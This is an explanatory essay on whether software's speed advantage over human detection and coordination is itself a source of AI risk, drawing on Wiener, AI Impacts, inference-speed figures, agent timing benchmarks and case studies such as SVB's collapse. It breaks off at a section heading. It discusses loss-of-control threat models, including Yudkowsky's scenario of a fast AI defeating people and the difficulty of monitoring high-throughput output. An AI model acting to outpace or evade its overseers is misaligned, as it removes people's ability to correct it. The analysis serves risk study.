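# The speed advantage of software over human coordination as a source of AI risk

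## What is the argument that machine speed is a danger in itself?

Software can act, copy itself and react to other software much faster than people can notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) see this gap as a danger in itself. On their argument, even a program of ordinary ability could do serious harm if it finished before anyone could stop it, whereas the better-known arguments about AI catastrophe start from machines that outthink people.

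The idea goes back at least to Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Computers were then moving into industry. American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004).

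### Wiener's warning

Wiener completely rejected the belief, which he attributed to ordinary people, that a machine produces only what people have put into it and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. Checkers programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

Wiener's point about speed, though, doesn't depend on machines being original. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". The people in charge may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished. They can in theory criticise and correct it at any time, but their criticism may come too late to matter. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines'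 performance, and he gave the example of a car. Even with working brakes, the car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and move her foot.

To control a fast machine, people need a way to stop it and must also recognize in time that they should. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, meaning that people act, observe the result and adjust. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have a switch that would stop a machine but not know until too late that they ought to use it. Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water in his master's absence and nearly drowns before the master comes back. Wiener asked what would have happened if the boy had had to look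 for the stopping charm in his master's library. The boy might have drowned before finding it, even though the charm existed and he was free to use it.

Another example involves a slow process. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The danger evidently depends on how fast the process runs compared with the people who are supposed to correct it, not on its absolute speed. Wiener wrote at the end of the article that trouble arises wherever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is slower. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of what faster computing does to economies and institutions, likewise starts from the observation that nothing would change if everything sped up equally.

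A machine's speed is dangerous only when its instructions are wrong, because people then have no chance to correct them before the work is complete. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His gravest case was a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its designers would have to train it on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Sandberg distinguishes the two problems, using "cybernetic gaps" for gaps in speed between computation and the people controlling it, and "ethical gaps" for those between computation and the human world in which people settle its goals.

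Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, and that it does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. This reply has some force on will and originality, but it does little to answer the point about timing, since the apprentice's broom was also following instructions.

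### The argument in four premises

A more formal statement comes from AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In slightly different words, the premises are these:

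1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. (Empirical.)
2. The faster things change, the less control people have over them, because it takes time to make a choice that is any better than random. (Mostly empirical.)
3. Events could come to move so fast that people play almost no part in them. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
4. If people play no continuing part in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human lights. (Partly a matter of values.)

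The argument depends mostly on the claim that control takes time. AI Impacts uses "control" to mean the ordinary ways in which people keep themselves safe: noticing problems and responding while they are small, changing course, foreseeing trouble and preparing for it, and trying to understand a situation before choosing what to do. Some of this has to happen while events are under way, but some can happen years before. Sandberg mentions the airbag, whose control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. No driver takes part in that decision, yet it would be odd to say that people have lost control of airbags, because engineers worked out beforehand what the bag should do. Control surely takes time, but that time need not fall during the emergency. The need for time is most troubling when people have not foreseen a problem or have foreseen it wrongly.

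The last premise combines a factual claim, that a future nobody steers will seldom turn out the way people would have wanted, with a value judgment about what counts as "bad". Two people could agree on every fact about speed and still disagree about this premise. Suppose a world is rich and peaceful, but machines decide everything and people have no say. One person would call that a disaster because she values self-government in itself, while another would ask only whether the people living there are safe and well.

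The argument is worded cautiously throughout ("may", "could", "likely"), so its premises support the conclusion that there is a risk but give no figure for it. AI Impacts also lists objections, for instance that AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as their arrival. The same reasoning applies at smaller scales, where a firm could lose its capital, or a hospital its records, before anyone with authority understood what was happening. Few people would dispute that these outcomes are bad, so the argument in these cases depends almost entirely on the facts.

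### Fast action and fast change

AI Impacts distinguishes four things that "speed" can mean in this argument. AI systems may act much faster than the human activity they replace. New AI systems may arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. AI may produce other inventions, including weapons, unusually quickly. Society may also change faster because of all three. For most purposes, these four meanings reduce to two versions of the argument.

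In the fast-action version of the argument, a system acts faster than its overseers can. Somebody is responsible for the system and may even be watching it, but the damage is complete or well advanced before that person can do anything useful. The usual example is the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes.

In one version of the argument, technology and society change faster than institutions adapt. Legislators, courts, regulators and researchers fall behind by months or years. AI Impacts quotes Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on AI risk in 2021. Carlsmith was concerned about the calendar time between the first "warning shots", meaning early and limited accidents with AI, and the arrival of highly capable systems that plan and act strategically. If that interval is short, he argued, researchers and policymakers will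 have less time to learn from the accidents.

Fast action and fast technological change can occur separately. A trading program can act faster than its supervisor can respond, even in a decade when the technology hardly changes, and a legislature can fall years behind an invention whose users have all day to think before each use. The remedies also differ, since a better way to slow or stop a trading program does nothing for a slow legislature. The two are still connected, because AI systems that did research very quickly would also bring new technology very quickly. What follows is mainly about fast action, and fast change matters here chiefly where slow institutions delay the response to a fast system.

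AI Impacts treats fast action as part of a broader argument that people will lose control to AI because AI is superior to them. This is defensible, since speed is one kind of superiority, but it makes it easy to confuse being faster with being more intelligent. The argument about speed is only interesting in its own right if the two ideas stay distinct.

### Speed without greater intelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the usual term for a fast mind, "speed superintelligence", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a system that can "do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in Chen 2023, *From HLAI to Superintelligence*). He distinguished it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of a large number of smaller intellects working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human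 mind and vastly smarter.

His simplest case of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom then imagined how the world would look to the ten-thousandfold mind when a friend drops a teacup. The cup would sink towards the carpet over several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (This is a little generous. A cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which at that rate comes to about an hour and a quarter.)

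Bostrom's definition requires a machine to do everything that a human intellect can do, while Wiener required only that it be quick at some limited task. Such a machine can be called a *modest system*, meaning software that is no more capable than a competent person at the task in hand, and often far less capable, as the broom was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI, imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The AI takes about a week to acquire tools that work as fast as it thinks, first through specially designed proteins and then through molecular machinery. At that speed, a week is equivalent to more than 19,000 years of human thought. In his scenario, once the AI has these tools, events happen on its time scale, and people lose before they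 can finish thinking that they should act.

Yudkowsky's example is a weak case for the danger of speed alone, because his AI also needs the brilliance to work out how proteins fold and design a new technology from them. In the same chapter he quoted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Presumably it would not, and if a catastrophe requires insight, no amount of speed will make up for the lack of it. The argument from speed concerns catastrophes that require no such insight, where a system can do harm by acting before people can intervene.

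Yudkowsky's scenario rightly depends on fast tools as well, since fast thinking does nothing to the world until something moves. Sandberg observed that the physical world is slow from the standpoint of a fast controller, because signals take time to travel and large machinery takes longer to respond than small. A faster processor spends more of its cycles waiting for the same mechanical arm. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that a civilisation of outstanding scientists running at ten thousand times human speed would notice that waiting for experimental results was holding it up, and would work to reduce the wait. That may be so, but this reply is again about very able minds. For a modest system, the effect of speed depends on how much of the harmful process takes place inside computers, as selling shares,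 deleting files and sending commands to other programs do.

### Response time, coordination delay, serial speed and throughput

Arguments about speed easily go wrong when one word is used for several quantities. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

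Suppose ten bakers each take an hour to make a cake. They start at six in the morning from a recipe card that mistakenly lists salt instead of sugar. At eight the shop assistant tastes a cake and discovers the mistake. She has no authority to stop the kitchen, so she calls the manager, the manager tries to contact the owner, and the owner's order to stop reaches the bakers at ten. By then they have made forty bad cakes.

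*Response time* is the time from the start of a harmful process until people's action against it takes effect, here the four hours from six to ten. *Coordination delay* is the part of the response time that people spend informing others, agreeing and getting authority, here the two hours from eight to ten. If the owner had let the assistant stop the kitchen on her own judgement, the bakery would have lost twenty cakes.

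The other two terms describe the bakers. *Serial speed* is how fast one worker, or one running program, completes steps that must follow one another, here one cake an hour. *Throughput* is how much work all the workers or running copies complete per unit of time, here ten cakes an hour. Doubling each baker's speed would result in eighty bad cakes by ten o'clock, and so would hiring ten more bakers who work at the old speed. The trouble would show sooner with the faster bakers, who would finish their first bad cakes at half past six, while the larger team would finish its first at seven. In both cases, the bakers would be no more skilled and the telephone calls would take as long as before.

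Extra workers speed up a job only if it can be divided. Sandberg's example is adding up a list of numbers. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to sum 1,024 numbers. Enough processors can add all the pairs at once, then the pairs of sums, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. The steps in calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another by gravity must be done in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Computer scientists compare the total amount of work, *T*, with the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, *C*. More processors save time when *C* is much smaller than *T*, but the job still takes at least as long as *C*, and only greater serial speed can reduce that minimum.

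Responding to an emergency also involves a chain of this kind. Someone must notice the problem before anyone can diagnose it, and the person with authority must hear the diagnosis before deciding what to do. Adding people may help with the diagnosis, but it does not remove any of these steps, and it can add more because each new person must be briefed.

This may be why organisations are often slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could, but only because the company had already decided, perhaps over months or years, to put someone there and had told them what to do. If something happened that the procedures did not cover, the employee would have to ask a manager, and coordination would delay the response.

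## How much faster than people is software?

The largest ratio in use is ten million to one, which AI researcher Andrew Critch used in a 2022 post about explaining the risks of AI to newcomers. He would show people a slow-motion film in which the figures hardly seem to move, then ask them to imagine a year in which AI systems worldwide think and act ten million times faster than people, who would look like plants or rocks to such systems. Jack Clark recommended the post in *Import AI 384*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, and called the gap between human and machine speed of thought the best argument for AI risk.

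The ratio of ten million compares individual components. It divides a processor's clock speed, about a billion ticks a second (1 GHz), by a neuron's firing rate, perhaps a hundred times a second (100 Hz). But the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second and a typical one perhaps once, so the same method could give anything from a million to a billion.

A bigger problem is that dividing a processor's tick rate by a neuron's firing rate is a poor way to compare how fast software and people think. The brain's neurons all work at the same time, so a great deal can happen in a hundredth of a second, while a processor may need millions of ticks to do anything a person would recognise as a step of thinking.

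Some of Critch's readers made similar objections. One thought a ten-millionfold advantage was implausible, because good image-recognition programs can barely process 60 frames a second. But the same reader thought a hundredfold advantage was quite possible and that the argument would still mostly hold. That is probably right, because software a hundred times faster than people could do nearly 17 hours of human work during a ten-minute phone call between two managers.

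### How fast people are

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. People speak conversational English at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate the information rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to Clark, their figures for specific activities are 10 for typing, 11.8 for competitive Rubik's cube solving, 5 for memory contests and 18 for memorising a deck of cards at speed.

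*The transmission sense of information* (2008) contains a version of the calculation behind the typing figure. A good touch typist types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about 4.5 letters on average, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.3 bits. The typist therefore produces 2 × 4.5 × 1.3 = 11.7 bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the human rate of about 10 bits per second as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second by acting. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but moving the finger slightly differently to reach the same key does not. The rate leaves out most of what the brain processes, since the senses take in at least a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

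Zheng and Meister suggest that 10 bits per second was enough for human ancestors because their surroundings changed slowly. Snails get by on even less, but they are too slow to cross a highway safely. Today's roads are built for the speed at which people think. Zheng and Meister imagine that once people no longer drive, engineers could redesign roads for machines that work at thousands of bits per second, and people would then be wise to keep off them.

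### The maximum speed of a language model

Most of today's general-purpose AI systems are built on language models, which write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, from memory into the circuits that do the arithmetic. The next token depends on the one before, so the chip then has to fetch the weights all over again. This puts a ceiling on the serial speed of a single stream of text:

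*maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can fetch each second. Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for any given token. If a model has 50 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte, the chip must read 50 gigabytes for every token. A chip that reads 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second can do this 160 times a second. That is about 120 words a second, which is 48 times the pace of conversation and 30 times the pace of silent reading.

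In the same example, Critch's factor of ten million shrinks to about fifty when speed is measured in words. At a billion ticks a second, the chip takes about eight million ticks to write each word. A person speaking at 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds per word, or 40 ticks of a 100 Hz clock. The chip ticks ten million times faster but needs about 200,000 times as many ticks per word, and dividing the first number by the second gives about fifty.

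On the typist's scale, 120 words a second is about 700 bits per second. This overstates a language model's information rate, because much of what it writes during a task is intermediate reasoning, and any reasoning that doesn't affect the outcome carries no information in Zheng and Meister's sense.

### Batches, more chips and special hardware

In *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI trends institute Epoch, worked out how far providers can raise this ceiling. Erdil begins with a single chip, where the time per token is either the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. For one user, reading the weights takes far longer, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

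Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch. Once the chip has fetched a set of weights, it can apply them to every request in the batch before fetching the next set. On Erdil's figures for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, a batch can include about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights. In this simplified case, each user gets text as quickly as before, and the chip produces about 300 times as much text in total. Real gains are smaller, partly because the chip must also read stored data for each conversation. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut costs by a factor of 2.6.

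Batching does not speed up a single stream, but a provider can do so by dividing the weights among several chips, so that each has less to read. By the bandwidth formula alone, one H100 could run Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, at about 24 tokens per second. Erdil calculated that 26 H100s could reach 234 tokens per second.

Beyond 26 chips, the model gets slower because the extra time the chips spend exchanging results outweighs the time saved on reading. The chips have to pool their results several times in each of the model's many layers, and each exchange takes some microseconds, more when more chips take part. This limits the model's speed even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. Faster memory doesn't shorten these exchanges, so it helps less than the formula suggests. Erdil found that doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20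 per cent or less when the texts are short. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed.

Speculative decoding offers a way around the rule of one reading per token. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 80 per cent and the small model guesses five tokens at a time, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Allowing for the small model's running time, Erdil estimated that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. The formula therefore limits passes per second, and it limits tokens per second only when each pass produces one token.

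The highest speeds come from specialised chips. The American company Cerebras makes one that is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, where the circuits can reach it quickly. Willison (2024) reported that it ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second. By 2026, Cerebras hardware was running far larger models even faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, ran at 981 tokens per second, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis verified. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times the standard speed.

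Taalas, a start-up, claims that its chip generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The speed comes from building the weights of one model into the chip's circuits, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls "casting the model into silicon". The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and no longer new. *Taalas HC1*, a post by a contractor who has worked for the company, confirms that the chip is extremely fast but says that heavy compression of the weights clearly reduces output quality.

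| Source of text | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Person in conversation | about 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service (implied by OpenAI's figures) | about 54 | 16 |
| Worked example above | 160 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (OpenAI) | up to 750 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips (VentureBeat) | 981 | 294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip (Taalas) | 17,000 | 5,100 |

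Most users get speeds far below the fastest available. The Cerebras result for Kimi K2.6 was 23 times the median among cloud providers, so the median was about 43 tokens per second, or 13 times speaking pace. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on OpenAI's plans, puts the existing fast modes of two leading products at roughly 100 and 150 tokens per second. The hundredfold advantage that was the cautious estimate in 2022 is now commercially available for writing text. Even the Taalas chip would have to be about two thousand times faster to reach a ten-million-fold advantage.

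### How long agents take over whole tasks

An AI agent that writes quickly doesn't necessarily finish a job quickly. To operate a computer, it has to look at the screen, decide what to do, click or type, wait for the program to respond and look again. *OSWorld* (2024), a standard test of this ability, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors. Computer science students who hadn't used the programs before took a median of 112 seconds per task and got about 72 per cent right.

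The agents of 2025 were much slower. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of the tasks. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers estimate should take someone with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds, though they don't report timing anyone. Both agents succeeded in creating a user account with access to a single folder, but Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes and GTA1 nearly twice as long.

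The agents spent most of this time on calls to large models that planned each step and then judged or reflected on the results, and very little on moving the mouse and typing. The calls got slower as a task went on because the agent sent a history of all its earlier steps with each request.

Mistakes also wasted time. When GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, its planning model correctly chose to click a list in the settings, but a second model, which translated plans into screen positions, kept selecting the tab bar instead. The agent repeated this for 27 minutes before abandoning the approach.

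Abhyankar and colleagues concluded from the published records of 16 agents that the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The range is approximate because they did not simply count extra steps. They compared agents' success rates with an efficiency score that also penalises steps wasted on failed tasks.

Agents had improved a great deal by September 2026, when *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 configurations of models and settings on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5, also on low, averaged 86 seconds and scored 87.6 per cent. The slowest configuration averaged more than 12 minutes per task.

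Eight of the 56 agents had average times below the students' 112 seconds, and six of those eight also scored higher than the students. The comparison is rough because the agents' times are means over 50 tasks, while the students' time is a median over all 369. People who knew the software would also have been faster than the students. Still, the best agents now seem to work at about the pace of a person new to the program, far short of the fifty- or hundredfold advantage software has in writing text.

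The difference comes from everything an agent has to do besides generating tokens. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 1,580 tokens per task on its low setting, which OpenAI's Ultrafast service could produce in about two seconds. But in these tests, the agent's side of the work took 76 seconds per task, including sending requests and waiting for the model to read each new screenshot. The desktop took another 14 seconds.

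Aggarwal and colleagues tried to remove most of the waiting on the desktop. They built a connection that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with two or three seconds in the usual systems. The agent got slower, averaging 99 seconds per task. The usual delay had given the program time to respond, and the new screenshots often arrived before the program had finished responding. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and saw the window only after requesting another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

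Reducing a model's reasoning could also slow it down. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on its low reasoning setting and 268 on medium, because it made more mistakes on low and had to repeat steps. Doing more each time the model read the screen saved time. GPT-6 Astra finished one spreadsheet task in 97 seconds when it worked through the rows in seven rounds of action, and in 40 seconds when it filled in the whole column at once.

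Timings like these are still scarce. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, points out that benchmarks often report only the success rate, which makes it hard to compare the speed of systems from different papers. The tests above cover only agents that work through a screen made for people. An agent that sends commands directly to other programs doesn't need screenshots, so the delays measured here are a poor guide to its speed.

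METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task that the model completes about half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so a model with a time horizon of two hours might take five minutes or five hours to do a two-hour task. A rising time horizon shows that models can handle longer tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly they do them.

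### Many copies at once

Software's advantage over people is larger in total output than in the speed of a single running system, because a company with one working copy of a program can run as many more as it has chips for. Erdil calculates an efficient way to serve DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, at the prices and speeds that customers seem to prefer. It uses 54 H100 chips to answer 247 requests at once, each at 116 tokens per second. Each user receives text at about 35 times speaking pace. Together, the chips produce about 21,500 words a second, roughly what 8,600 people would say if they all talked at once. At Erdil's rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, this costs $108 an hour.

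The same multiplication turns a small lead in serial speed into a large one in output. An agent that takes 89.5 seconds to do a desktop task finishes about 40 in an hour, while a student who takes 112 seconds finishes about 32. Running in parallel, 250 such agents finish around 10,000 an hour. A few hundred students could do as many, but an employer would first have to find and hire them and explain the job to each. Each new copy of an agent starts with everything the first one had, including any mistake in its instructions.

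Extra copies and extra processors help only with work that can be divided, such as searching thousands of files or trying the same password on thousands of accounts. One of Critch's readers suggested conversation as another example. Software with ordinary human social skills could talk to thousands of people at once, hang up on anyone it failed to persuade and call somebody else.

High throughput also makes software harder to monitor. About 5,400 people, each reading 240 words a minute without a break, would be needed to keep up with the text from those 54 chips.

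## How long do people take to respond, and when is that too long?

Even if those 5,400 people read every word the chips produced, spotting trouble would be only the first step in their response. A person can press a button almost as soon as a light comes on, but only if she already knows what the light means and is allowed to press the button.

### From detection to action

A response has six stages: detecting that something is wrong, understanding it, informing the people who can act, deciding what to do, authorising the decision and acting on it. The stages can overlap, and a good procedure can remove some of them, but any one can take up most of the response time.

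In November 1988, the slow stage was informing people. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written a worm, a program that copies itself across a network on its own. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) dates its release to 6 p.m. on 2 November. At 12:34 a.m., Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted the warning "There may be a virus loose on the Internet". Sudduth knew about the worm because Morris had told him, and his message explained how to stop it. But the worm had clogged the network, and according to the appeals court that later upheld Morris's conviction, the message got through too late to help.

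The slow stage of the response to the Code Red worm in 2001 was installing the patch. The worm entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, which the security firm eEye had made public on 18 June. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. An early version of the worm appeared on 12 July, and two eEye analysts worked through the following night to analyse it. A much more infectious version appeared on 19 July. It still infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours, because their owners had not installed the patch.

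*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that most of those owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks. The worm became active again on 1 August and had infected about 275,000 machines by midnight.

How long people need to understand a problem depends on what they intend to do about it. Moore and colleagues point out that recognising a worm's traffic well enough to block it is far easier than understanding the flaw it uses. Writing a patch is harder still and usually takes days.

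### Why groups are slower than their members

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

Few organisations need every pair of people to talk, and a warning can spread quickly without that. If everyone who has heard it calls one new person every three minutes, 1,024 people will know within half an hour. Agreement takes longer because people have to reply, some replies will conflict, and a new fact can force everyone to start again.

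Authority is also often divided, as it was between the shop assistant and the owner of the bakery. If two departments or agencies each control part of the remedy, either can delay it. Each handover adds the time it takes to reach someone, which at three in the morning may be longer than all the other stages combined.

False alarms give people a reason to wait. Suppose that stopping a system costs $1 million and, if the danger is real, prevents $20 million of damage. On average, stopping pays whenever the chance of real danger is above 5 per cent. But a manager who stopped the system each time the chance was just above 5 per cent would be wrong about nineteen times out of twenty, and few managers would keep their jobs after that many false alarms. She will probably ask for more evidence, even though the damage may be growing while she waits.

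In finance, a false alarm can also create the danger it was meant to prevent. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explains in *Managing Financial Crises* (2025) that people may take an oversized response as a sign that conditions are worse than they had thought. He advised making the response forceful enough to convince people but still in proportion to the problem. Officials have to find that balance quickly, with only some of the facts.

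Another problem is that no company wants to stop before its rivals do. A company that halts a profitable system may lose customers to competitors that keep theirs running, and if the danger comes from all the systems together, halting one does little to reduce it. Depositors are in a similar position during a bank run. Those who withdraw early get their money in full, so a depositor who holds back for the good of the bank mostly helps other people and may lose her own savings.

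### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and was trying to raise new capital. The next day, depositors asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, according to California's bank regulator, the DFPI (2023). This was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and an average of almost $90 million a minute.

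Barr described the response from inside the Federal Reserve, which lends to banks in an emergency if they pledge assets as security. On Thursday morning, SVB had pledged a little over $5 billion, compared with more than $150 billion in uninsured deposits. Around midday it asked for a loan, which the Federal Reserve granted, but withdrawals drained the account within hours. Late that afternoon, the bank said it would need more. Federal Reserve staff worked with it through the night to find other assets it could pledge and arrange to lend against them.

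The bank ended Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, as the California commissioner, Hewlett (2023), told the Senate. Customers could keep submitting withdrawal requests online all night. By Friday morning, the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more that day, which it couldn't have paid even if it had pledged everything available. The state closed the bank that day.

Earlier bank runs had given officials much more time. In 2008, Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual $19 billion over sixteen, according to estimates in the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB's failure. SVB lost deposits at more than thirty times the daily rate of either. The review attributes the speed to a close network of investors and technology firms who read the same social media and withdrew together. Online banking also sped up the run because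 no one had to queue. The depositors made their own decisions, so software was not acting by itself. But each depositor could act without anyone's permission, while officials had to work together to lend.

The supervisors were slowest before the run. They had found many of SVB's weaknesses, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to deal with its problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it. Seven months is more than 600 times as long as the eight hours in which depositors asked to withdraw $42 billion.

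The review describes most of the obstacles that slow groups down. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to change SVB's ratings but usually sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington first. Formal action against a bank of SVB's size needed the Washington staff's approval. Supervisors also felt pressure to collect more evidence before criticising a bank. The review concludes that they were "too deliberative".

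A quicker response on Thursday night would probably not have saved SVB. The review blames the bank's managers and directors first, and says better preparation for emergency borrowing could have made the failure more orderly but would likely not have prevented it. Officials could have made the most difference in the preceding months, when they were not under time pressure.

Officials did act quickly over the weekend. On Sunday 12 March, they announced that all depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, would have access to their money on Monday, and that other banks could borrow on generous terms. They had to design the lending programme in two days, but they already had the legal power to protect uninsured deposits and to lend in an emergency.

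### Slow and fast public decisions

Passing a new law takes much longer than using an existing one. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the general-purpose rules until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. Many of the duties for "high-risk" systems take effect even later.

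The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, while legislators were still working on the draft, and they had to add such rules to a text built around each system's intended use.

Much of this time allowed companies and the public to object, elected representatives to amend the text, and firms to prepare. A legislature that could pass such a law within a day would be dangerous in other ways. Still, stopping a harmful process through new legislation will probably take years.

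The grounding of American air traffic on 11 September 2001 shows how fast a large group can act when most of the arrangements already exist. At about 9:42 a.m., Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command center, learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. He ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and by about 12:15 p.m. the skies over the 48 contiguous states were clear of civilian traffic.

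Sliney's order was new, but carrying it out mostly required familiar work. He could give it without waiting for a committee. Controllers were already in radio contact with the pilots, and they diverted flights and held aircraft on the ground whenever the weather was bad. Each controller handled the aircraft in one area, so the thousands of pilots never had to agree among themselves. No airline lost out to a rival by obeying, because the order applied to all of them.

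Even this was too slow to stop the attack. The hijackers had taken over the first aircraft at about 8:14, almost an hour and a half before Sliney's order. Three of the four hijacked aircraft had crashed by then, and the fourth crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The order guarded against further hijackings that morning, though none came. The controllers had excellent procedures for clearing the sky, but none for recognising several hijackers who intended to crash.

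### The arithmetic of delay

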